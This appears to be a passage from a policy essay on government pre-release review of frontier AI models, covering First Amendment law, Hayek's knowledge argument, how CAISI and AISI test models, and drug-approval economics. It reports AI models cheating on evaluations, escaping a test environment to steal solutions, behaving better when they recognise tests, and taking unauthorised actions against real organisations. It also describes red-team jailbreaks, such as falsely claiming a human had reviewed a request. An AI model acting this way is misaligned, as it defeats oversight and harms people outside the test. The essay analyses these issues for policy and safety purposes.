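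### Whether a model is speech

The rule against prior restraint helps a developer only if releasing a model involves speech. The most useful precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student and wanted to publish its source code, but the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California held that source code was protected expression because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint.

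The panel's complaints would be familiar to a developer in 2026. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants couldn't get meaningful review in court. Officials had 90 days to decide on a licence or refer the application to the president, but a referral had no deadline. *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, because the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed the encryption rules before the rehearing took place.

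Mark and Scher think *Bernstein* would protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss but not a model's weights. The *Bernstein* panel had left open whether object code was speech, and weights resemble object code because they instruct a machine and no human can read them. On this view, an order against publishing weights might not restrict speech. A developer would reply that, unlike most programs, a language model exists to produce language, so banning the publication of its weights would also suppress everything people would have written with them.

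A model's answers are the easiest part of it to treat as speech. Someone who uses Claude to draft a pamphlet is still its author, and the Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information as well as to express it. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge in California treated a satirical video made with AI as its creator's protected speech and blocked a state law against deceptive election content.

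A Florida judge was more doubtful in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued the company behind Character.AI over the death of her son, who had formed an attachment to one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. The judge let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's words were speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

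When Mark and Scher published their paper in September 2025, the Supreme Court had never ruled on whether a language model's output is speech, and no later decision seems to have settled the question. The rulings on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon don't settle it, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California protected the company's own public criticism of the government, not what Claude writes.

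### A thirty-day review under secret criteria

Suppose the voluntary system became compulsory and the courts treated releasing a model as speech. Developers would have to submit every covered model to the government for up to 30 days. Officials would judge it by a classified standard and could block its release.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) limits how a censor may work. Ronald Freedman, a cinema manager in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court and prove that the ban is justified. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the court must rule quickly.

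Thirty days might be brief enough. In 1968 the Court rejected a Chicago film-licensing scheme under which 50 to 57 days could pass before the case reached a court. In 1971 it gave customs officers 14 days to start proceedings over an obscene import and the trial court another 60 to decide. The rest of the imagined review would be hard to defend in court. Officials could stop a model without asking a judge, and the developer would have to prove that it met a standard it couldn't read. If the scheme, like the June order, set no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, the 30 days wouldn't be a real limit on the delay.

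The secrecy would conflict more directly with *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988). An Ohio city had let its mayor decide which newspapers could put vending racks on public property, on whatever terms he thought necessary and reasonable. The Court held that a newspaper could challenge this power without first applying for a permit. A publisher that needs the mayor's approval may soften its coverage to get it. Without a standard for the mayor's decisions, a court also can't tell whether a refusal was biased.

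Hoefer sees a serious case for each of two standards for restricting models, but complains that officials are choosing between them without saying so. Officials might restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other models, in which case Anthropic's claim that rival models could find the same flaws would be a strong defence. Or they might restrict any model with a sensitive ability, because nobody can take the ability back once it has spread. Anthropic's claim would then be irrelevant.

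The government could argue that a secret standard still limits discretion, since a judge could read it in private and check whether officials had followed it. It could also argue that *Lakewood* doesn't apply. The Court was concerned with permits closely connected to expression and contrasted them with building permits, which are rarely useful for censorship. Testing whether a model can break into a hospital network looks more like inspecting a building than judging a newspaper's views.

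*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) would help the government here. The Court let Chicago require permits for large park events without following the *Freedman* procedures, because the city applied the same rule whatever people planned to say. The city still needed adequate standards. The government could fairly claim the same treatment for a review limited to hacking ability, though a secret threshold might not meet even the requirement for adequate standards.

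Mark and Scher warn that the line is blurred for language models, because reviewers test them by reading what they write. If a model were required to refuse to give instructions for making a virus, a court might treat the requirement as a content-based restriction on speech. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They think it could, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban even training in peaceful dispute resolution for designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that either group in the case was planning an imminent attack on the United States.

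### Requests backed by threats

The existing American system is voluntary, so a developer who sued would first have to show that the government had coerced it into cooperating. *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) is the main precedent. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court held that the scheme was censorship in practice.

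In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its politics. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. The test is whether a reasonable person would understand the official to be threatening adverse action to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording, tone and power, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

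OpenAI could have begun to build a reasonable case of this kind in June 2026, since the request to stagger GPT-5.6 came two weeks after the order against Anthropic. But no named official is on record as threatening to punish a refusal. The bigger difficulty is that the regulator in *Vullo* allegedly wanted to punish the rifle association's advocacy, while the White House said it wanted to test a model's security. Pressure to delay a product for safety reasons may be coercive without being an attack on speech.

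A plaintiff can also win at the Supreme Court and still get no damages. After the Court's decision in *Vullo*, an appeals court held in 2025 that the regulator was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted. An official who pressures an AI developer could claim the same immunity until a court decides a case about an AI model.

### What would survive if Congress acted

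Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system for AI models would probably survive a First Amendment challenge if Congress enacted it with clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts and the burden of proof on the government. Neither is a neutral observer. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, and their paper starts from the view that restricting dangerous models is in the public interest. But their legal argument also helps critics of the present system, because each of the four safeguards is missing or weak in the 2026 arrangements.

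They are less hopeful that the government could make rules quickly. A major federal rule normally goes to the White House budget office for up to 90 days, then out for public comment for 30 to 60 days, or up to 180 for a complicated rule, and then back to the budget office for up to 90 more. Even with a 30-day comment period, that could take seven months, about as long as open-weight models need to catch up. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, and courts sometimes allow shortcuts for security. Courts let aviation officials skip public comment on a rule for revoking the licences of pilots considered security risks, even though the officials issued it more than a year after the attacks of September 2001. Such shortcuts let the agency act faster but give outsiders less chance to object.

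### China and the control of content

Libertarian critics often point to China to show how review might spread from safety to opinion. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the free-market James Madison Institute, traces this shift from 2022, when China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it extended registration and security assessments to generative AI services for the public. Loesel argues that officials meant these requirements to be light but began to withhold approval until a model's answers suited them, which turned registration into a licensing system.

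China's rules partly support this account. Under the 2022 rules, platforms had ten working days after starting a service to file their details, which is registration in Friedman's sense. In practice, a company now needs the regulator to accept its filing before it offers a chatbot to the public. However, the government controlled the content of AI services from the beginning, extending its existing internet censorship to a new product. The 2023 measures required these services to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard directed developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and ensure that a model declined at least 95 per cent of the questions it was supposed to refuse.

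In the United States, by contrast, Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, and a developer can sue a censor in an independent court. Mark and Scher also distinguish between stopping a model from giving bioweapon instructions and the censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which changes the subject when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests. They consider the first closer to controlling conduct.

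Chinese regulators turned a filing requirement into a licence without a new law, because they could keep a company waiting. The same could happen in the United States. Loesel imagines an American reviewer who asks for proof that a model won't help build a cyber weapon, and a successor who asks why the model disagrees with federal policy. He would keep CAISI's voluntary tests, because CAISI can examine a model without delaying its release.

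The Trump administration has already put some of its preferences about AI content in writing, in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed in July 2025. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers. A vendor can meet part of the requirement by disclosing the instructions it gives its model. The order applies only to government purchases, and a government may choose the software it uses.

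Courts limit the government's freedom to attach conditions to its spending. In a 2013 case about grants to fight AIDS, the Supreme Court held that the government could not use funding conditions to control what recipients said outside the programme it was paying for. But a developer may find it simplest to train one model for all its customers, so a condition on federal sales could change the answers the public gets even if no official demands that change.

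The order gives officials no power over releases, and Executive Order 14409 gives them no power over political content. Critics see a danger in using the two together, for instance if an official who wanted a more agreeable model delayed its security review. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* would forbid this if a developer could prove it. But if a developer quietly retrained its model to get through the review, a court would have no order to strike down, and customers wouldn't know they had anything to complain about.

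## Whether a government reviewer can know enough

A court that makes officials follow a fair procedure still can't give them the knowledge to judge a model. Many free-market critics, drawing on Hayek's 1945 argument about economic planning, doubt that anyone has that knowledge before a model is released. Test results from 2025 and 2026 support this doubt much more strongly for some dangers than for others.

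### Hayek's argument

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked whether one authority or many separate people should plan the use of a society's resources. He thought the answer depended on the kind of knowledge needed. He accepted that well-chosen experts might hold scientific knowledge best, although somebody has to choose them. But much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamer is about to sail half empty, which will be worthless next week. Such facts lose their value when officials combine them into statistics, so Hayek wanted to leave the decisions to the "man on the spot".

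That person also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and he can learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and its users economise, most of them without learning why. In a 1968 lecture, Hayek went further and described competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know.

The argument suits general-purpose AI models well because a model's risks depend on who uses it, which tools they connect it to and what safeguards are in place. No reviewer can test a combination that a company puts together after the review. Lyons contrasts models with drugs, whose chemistry is fixed and whose risks a trial can therefore measure. He borrows his colleague Bronwyn Howell's distinction between risk, where people can estimate the odds, and uncertainty, where they don't know what might go wrong. A certificate issued under uncertainty could lead customers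 to drop precautions they still need.

Developers face the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, and the fault became obvious only after the public began using the update.

That example also shows why Hayek's argument doesn't automatically favour the developer. Before a release, OpenAI's staff know nearly as little about the small company's office as the NSA does. They know their own model better than officials do, as Lyons says, but that is expertise, not the scattered knowledge Hayek had in mind. Prices don't help much here either. Unlike the price of tin, which reflects its scarcity, the price of an AI subscription doesn't reflect the damage a subscriber might do to a hospital.

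### How a pre-release test works

Testers first need access to the right versions of the model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both government bodies versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with design documents and the scores its filters produced.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting as much out of the model as a skilled attacker could. Testers give it tools, vary the instructions and let it try many times. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, points out that staff must also comb through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to tell whether it failed for lack of ability or because the question was faulty. AISI found that letting models use more computing power changes their measured ability and even how fast the most advanced models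 appear to be improving. It warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

Testers then compare the results with a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not by itself carry out a complete attack on a hardened target. OpenAI therefore rated Sol "High" rather than "Critical".

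*America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) argues that the government can't tell a new danger from an old flaw in a more powerful model. Bailey says the vulnerability behind the order against Anthropic also existed in weaker models that had been public since October 2025. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, covers its capabilities, security and safeguards, and compares it with earlier American and Chinese models. Such comparisons were missing from the public record in June.

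Completing a task proves that a model has the ability to do it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Suppose a model fails a hacking task in all 100 of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be 3 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An attacker who made 1,000 attempts with such a model would expect about 30 successes.

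### Where tests mislead

Models sometimes cheat on the tests used to evaluate them. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The evaluation group METR concluded that none of its capability figures for GPT-5.6 was a robust measurement, according to Forkast. Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had found an unknown software flaw and used it to escape a closed test environment. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* reports that the models then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the test's solutions. A score obtained that way doesn't measure how well a model can do the original task, although the escape itself revealed a worrying ability.

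A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. AISI later put an AI agent in a sealed environment and tried to hide where it was, but the agent still named the institute and identified one of the operators. Good behaviour in a test is therefore less reliable evidence of how a model will behave in real use, but a model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test.

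Thresholds go out of date. AISI estimated early in 2026 that the length of tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a threshold set at the level of January's best model would be about a sixth of the frontier a year later, and open-weight models would have passed it. Officials would then have to examine almost every new model or keep raising the threshold. Sacks said that the June order was meant to cover only models with a clear jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not incremental updates. But five updates that each improve a model's ability by 30 per cent would together multiply it by 3.7 without any clear jump.

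The tests also become outdated. IFP assumes that a set of evaluations can run for many years before it needs major changes, which seems optimistic given how soon models beat AISI's hardest network.

Testing can itself cause harm. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). AISI has since tightened its security, but the episode is a reason to be careful about how many agencies receive unprotected models.

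### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI had about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and one that could do all the tasks in Trump's AI Action Plan would need $84 million. The president's 2027 budget requested $27 million, but officials wrote it before Anthropic announced Mythos.

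Britain's AISI has almost six times the funding of America's CAISI and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. ABC News puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, apparently because its figure leaves out the loan.

Developers can outspend both. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip to search automatically for ways round GPT-5.6's safeguards. If an hour cost $1.50, the search cost about $1 million, or 7 per cent of CAISI's annual funding, for one kind of test on one family of models.

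CAISI gets outside help with some of its work. In October the private AI company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemical risks and the first from its partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale in 2025, so outside help can bring conflicts of interest. The Federation of American Scientists prefers federally funded research centres partly because their contracts restrict outside work, which keeps them from depending on the developers they assess.

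Money would not solve CAISI's leadership problems. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that officials' dislike of Anthropic, his former employer, was part of the reason, and the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that many people believed this. Collins (2026) reported in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months without giving a reason. These events are a fair example of Hayek's warning that relying on experts only shifts the difficulty to choosing them.

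A reviewer's expertise is also of little use if officials ignore it. CAISI seems to have tested Fable days before Anthropic withdrew it, but Transformer found that CAISI's work had little influence on the export order. In June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI still publishes some work. NIST, its parent institute, lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in August, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. But the recent model assessments on that list all cover Chinese models, so outsiders can't check how well CAISI judges American ones.

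These weaknesses are serious, but they don't show that governments in general can't test models. AISI has no more legal power over developers than CAISI has, yet it has become one of the world's leading testers.

### Flaws that government testers found

When Trump signed the June order, Dean Ball asked what the intelligence agencies would do in 30 days to make a model safer. The order directs officials to measure models' hacking ability, which does not change the models. Government testers have made models safer mainly by attacking their safeguards so that developers can fix them.

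GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of a model repaired before release. According to the security firm Penligent's summary of the model's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch. Each one bypassed the safeguards on many kinds of forbidden request. AISI developed some within hours, and they worked during long hacking tasks. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and countered them before release, though AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

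AISI had done comparable work on biological misuse the year before. It began attacking OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this work produced more than a dozen detailed reports and led OpenAI to change its products, its filters and how it enforces its rules. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

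Anthropic credits CAISI and AISI jointly with finding several vulnerabilities in the filters that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Testers could get past an early filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, and Anthropic patched the flaw. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that the company redesigned its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. Anthropic says the testers found vulnerabilities both before and after release, but doesn't say when they found each one.

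CAISI's best-documented discovery was of two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to the agent but found the flaws only when it tested the released product. Its staff at first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but when they combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

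These cases answer part of Ball's question by showing that thirty days is long enough to find and repair serious flaws, though both companies say that continuing work finds more than a single test does. It isn't clear that the American review of 2026 has found such flaws or led to their repair. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, but there is no public evidence that its extra tests during GPT-5.6's thirteen-day preview led to a repair.

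The cases also support Lyons's warning about certificates. AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round and expected more breaks, so a certificate saying the model had passed would have misled customers. A report on how long each break took would have been useful to them. Nobody needed a veto to get the flaws fixed, because the developers had invited the testers and wanted to know what they found.

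### The dangers a reviewer can judge

Supporters of review can accept all this and give the reviewer a smaller job. Officials could look for a few grave abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network or guiding an amateur through making a nerve agent, without certifying that a model is safe. They wouldn't have to predict what millions of customers will do, because these abilities are dangerous in the hands of anyone who gets past the safeguards. Knowing whether a model has such an ability is also closer to the scientific knowledge that Hayek thought experts might hold best. Bailey, who writes for AEI like Lyons, wants the government to have regular access to models before release and wants a stronger CAISI.

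Officials know more than any developer about some of these dangers. Nuclear weapon designs are secret, so a company's staff can't check a model's answers against real designs. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American arsenal, to build a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons.

The knowledge objection therefore fails against testing for hacking, chemical, biological or nuclear abilities, provided that officials treat finding none as weak evidence that a model has none. Officials can sometimes get results quickly. The Chinese model Kimi K3 launched on 16 July 2026, with its weights due by 27 July. CAISI (2026) and AISI tested it later that month and found its hacking ability well below that of the newest frontier models.

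The objection is largely right about harms that arise from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, flattery that reinforces a delusion, or a costly misunderstanding between two companies' agents. Developers can forecast some of these harms. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it rewrite the last reply in past conversations with GPT-5.5, and predicted that about 8.6 replies in 100,000 would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. But only the developer has those conversations, and people will find uses for a new model that they never tried with the old one. Officials would learn more about these harms by monitoring models after release.

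Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge applies less clearly to loss of control. A model that recognises tests might behave well for a reviewer and badly later, so officials can't rule the danger out. But nobody else has the missing knowledge either, including customers, and Hayek's remedy of letting people act and learn from the results works best when they can correct their mistakes. A reviewer who catches a model sabotaging its instructions before release still learns something important, though finding nothing wrong is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

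## What delay costs and the comparison with drug approval

Government testers can find real flaws in a model before its release, but everyone who would have used the model goes without it during the testing. A regulator can err by approving something harmful or by withholding something good. Economists have studied both errors in drug approval for half a century, and critics of AI review often cite their findings. The drug record is strong evidence against a full licensing system for AI, but much weaker evidence against a 30-day inspection.

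### The error that people can see

In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market because she thought its maker hadn't tested it enough. The drug deformed thousands of babies abroad, and President John F. Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. An official who approves a good drug a year early can't expect a medal. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, as saying that he couldn't find one congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised an approval were so common that the agency hadn't tried to count them.

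*A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the libertarian foundation FEE, uses the phrase "invisible graveyard" for people who die because a good drug came late. They are less visible than the victims of a bad drug, whom newspapers can interview. One official can do much of this damage. FDA staff told Seidman about a colleague with power over heart drugs who distrusted the drug companies and thought the market already had enough drugs. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972.

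The same bias probably affects AI review, but less strongly, because delay is easier to notice when a frontier model is a finished product with a launch date and impatient customers. When Fable became unavailable in June 2026, a start-up that depended on it sued within two weeks, and Trump had already postponed his own order because he feared losing ground to China. The harm from releasing a model can also be harder to see than the harm from a drug, since a hospital may never learn which model its attacker used. But officials won't hear about a model that a developer decided not to build because review made it too expensive.

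### The 1962 drug amendments

Until 1962, an American drug company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within a fixed period. This was close to a notice requirement with a waiting period. After thalidomide, Congress turned it into a full licensing system by removing the deadline, requiring proof that a drug was effective as well as safe, and letting the FDA supervise human trials.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how the 1962 change affected the number of new drugs. He modelled how that number had depended on the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs between 1948 and 1962, then projected the model forward. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but companies introduced only about 16.

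Sales from before the 1962 law suggest that the
missing drugs were a real loss, because most would probably not have been useless. If new drugs had been useless, their sales would have started high and fallen as doctors learned better. Outside hospitals, drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 14.0 per cent of sales in their categories a year after launch and 13.6 per cent after four years. Peltzman also counted the doubtful drugs in the American Medical Association's evaluations and found 8 among 80 from before the law and 2 among 94 from after it. This suggests the FDA did screen out some poor drugs, but he thought the saving was small.

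He estimated that consumers lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that did not reach the market, and about $50 million from weaker price competition. They saved at most $100–150 million by avoiding ineffective drugs, and he thought that figure should be cut by more than half. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases.

At hearings he held in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman, an economist, to name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman replied that he was no pharmacologist and that his argument included drugs nobody had developed, but he mentioned two heart drugs sold in Britain, practolol and oxprenolol. In the mid-1970s practolol's maker withdrew it from general use because it had damaged some patients' eyes. American officials had been right to keep practolol out, though nobody at the hearing could have known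 that.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas made a better objection in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, five years after Peltzman's study. Peltzman had blamed the law for the whole gap between the number of drugs he predicted and the actual number. But researchers might have been running out of easy discoveries, thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies, and better science had made safety tests more expensive. Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a control because it had the same science and the same fear after thalidomide, but did not require proof that drugs worked until 1971.

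Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Using Britain as the baseline leaves a roughly twofold decline attributable to the American law. Fuller statistical models gave a similar result, finding that regulation made each new drug 1.8 to 2.3 times as expensive to develop and accounted for more than a third of the total rise in cost. The models used assumptions that would tend to understate the law's effect. Peltzman was therefore right that the law had a large effect, but wrong to attribute the whole decline to it.

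William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in the two countries and also concluded that American caution had done more harm than good. He wanted the FDA to release drugs sooner and watch them more closely afterwards. His evidence impressed FDA officials, while Peltzman's economic analysis had not, and by 1974 he was telling Congress that the agency had improved markedly. Regulators can correct excessive caution, at least when someone shows them which drugs they are missing.

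Critics of AI review still use the FDA as a warning. Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance points out in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the agency approved 50 new drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025, about as many as a decade earlier, although companies were testing far more. His figures are much weaker evidence than Peltzman's because they don't show how many of the additional drugs worked.

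Even the best of this evidence is of limited use against Executive Order 14409. Most of the cost in the 1960s came from requiring companies to produce proof, which the order doesn't do. The evidence bears more directly on Hassett's idea of approving models the way the FDA approves drugs. Peltzman also admitted that his main method didn't suit unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs. He analyzed those separately and concluded that the law made consumers worse off in those cases too, but he had only a few disasters to reason from, and supporters of AI review are mainly worried about disasters that have never happened.

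### How strict a gate should be

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, say that calling a drug regulator too strict or too lax is "uninformed and vacuous" without saying how bad the disease is. Under the usual standard, a drug that doesn't work has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing its trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo asked what that chance should be to do the least total harm for each of 25 leading causes of death.

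They weighed the harm of a useless drug with side effects against the harm of leaving the disease untreated. They scored both on a scale from 0 to 1, using American figures for death and disability. The side effects of medical treatment scored 0.07, prostate cancer 0.05 and pancreatic cancer 0.71. They assumed that a drug entering the trial had a 50% chance of working, then calculated the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

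In the published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug. For pancreatic cancer it was 23.9 to 27.8 per cent, about ten times the usual standard, because dying patients with no other treatment have little to lose from a drug that fails. For prostate cancer it was only 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, so the FDA was too lax. In the 2015 version, the usual standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five.

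Libertarians can fairly cite the 20, but the same reasoning supports strict review of a model that might help someone start an epidemic. Withholding such a model for a month leaves people with last month's models, which are already very good, while releasing it could kill people who never used it. The reasoning supports hardly any review for a model with no new dangerous ability. Isakov and colleagues could look up how many people die of pancreatic cancer, but no comparable data exist for deaths from AI-assisted epidemics.

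### When the FDA loosened its rules for devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of Class III devices face the heaviest requirements, similar to those for new drugs. Makers of Class II devices must show that their device resembles an existing one. Class I devices need no testing, but their makers are more exposed to lawsuits over design, as ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) explains. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class, which lets researchers compare it with types that stayed in their class.

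*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) uses FDA records, patents and insurance claims to study the deregulation of medical devices. Innovation rose after deregulation, especially among smaller and less experienced firms, and severe adverse events did not increase. They fell for mature technologies and where makers faced more liability. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Fiedler reports that when a device type moved from Class III to the less strictly regulated Class II, the number of new devices rose by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5. He describes the safety results for these moves as mixed and somewhat noisy.

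In an earlier brief for the Cato Institute, Rogers suggested that Americans might be forgoing up to $55 billion a year in benefits because 2,500 other device types remain in Class II. That estimate assumes those types would behave like the ones the FDA deregulated, which were presumably the ones it thought safest.

The device study is good evidence against reviewing familiar products. An update to a model that millions of people have used for a year resembles a long-established type of scanner, but that comparison doesn't fit a model with far greater hacking ability than its predecessors. Rogers himself calls regulation before release "compelling" for risky, radical technologies.

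### What approval needs in order to work

Drug approval works as well as it does because of institutions that the FDA did not create alone, such as the medical profession and health insurers. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked whether frontier AI has similar institutions. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing and a veto that depends on the results. The table summarises their comparison.

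| What approval relies on | In medicine | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definite product | A molecule, the same for every patient | Customers can retrain a model or connect it to tools, which changes its risks |
| Known companies | Patents and registered trials identify them | The leading developers are known, but many other companies adapt and deploy their models |
| Dangers that tests can measure | Doctors know where to look, such as the liver, and trials supply large samples | There are no established indicators of catastrophic risk |
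| Tests that the regulator can see | The FDA follows trials as companies run them | Developers' records are uneven and often confidential |
| Control of unapproved products | Doctors, insurers and police make them hard to sell | Small laboratories and foreign developers may escape notice |

Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of risk indicators the biggest obstacles. Banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but didn't test for a large enough fall in house prices. AI testers could likewise miss a danger nobody has imagined. Enforcement requires staff as well as laws, and American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

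A veto also protects the public less in AI than in medicine. A drug that fails its trials goes unused, and hardly anyone would steal it. But a developer can keep using a blocked model internally, and a thief who copied the weights could run it anywhere.

Two of their observations support the case for review. Companies test more when they need approval, because the regulator's standard is usually higher than their own. The regulator also loses much of its leverage once a product is on sale. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, their makers had completed only 31 per cent of the follow-up studies they had promised.

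Carpenter and Ezell say their analysis is not "an impossibility result". American drug law began in 1906 by letting the government remove bad products, but not block most drugs before sale, and the science of clinical trials developed alongside later laws. AI evaluation has made some similar progress since 2024. AISI's simulated networks measure hacking ability far better than anything available then, although they measure what a model can do, not how much harm it will cause. Carpenter and Ezell point out that learning slowly is risky because the worst harm might come first.

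Castro rejects the comparison with drugs altogether, because he sees a model as an information product, more like software or a book. He instead compares pre-deployment review to the government's review of books written by former national security officials. That review covers few authors and a narrow class of secrets, yet it has produced years of disputes over delay.

### A break-even calculation

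Let p be the chance that a model has a grave flaw, s the chance that review finds and cures it, and L the loss that a cure would avoid. Let b be the benefit that the public loses for each day of waiting and T the number of days. Leaving aside compliance costs, which fall hardest on small firms, review pays if:

p × s × L > b × T

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a grave flaw would cause a loss (L) of $100 billion, that review would cure it with probability (s) 0.3, and that each day of delay forgoes benefits (b) of $50 million. A 30-day delay then costs $1.5 billion, and review saves an expected $30 billion if the flaw exists. Review is worth the delay if the probability of such a flaw (p) is above 5 per cent. For a delay of 90 days, the period in the draft order, p must be above 15 per cent.

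The table shows the smallest p at which review pays for other losses and delays.

| Loss avoided (L) | 5 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 8.3% | 50% | Never pays |
| $100 billion | 0.83% | 5% | 15% |
| $1 trillion | 0.083% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

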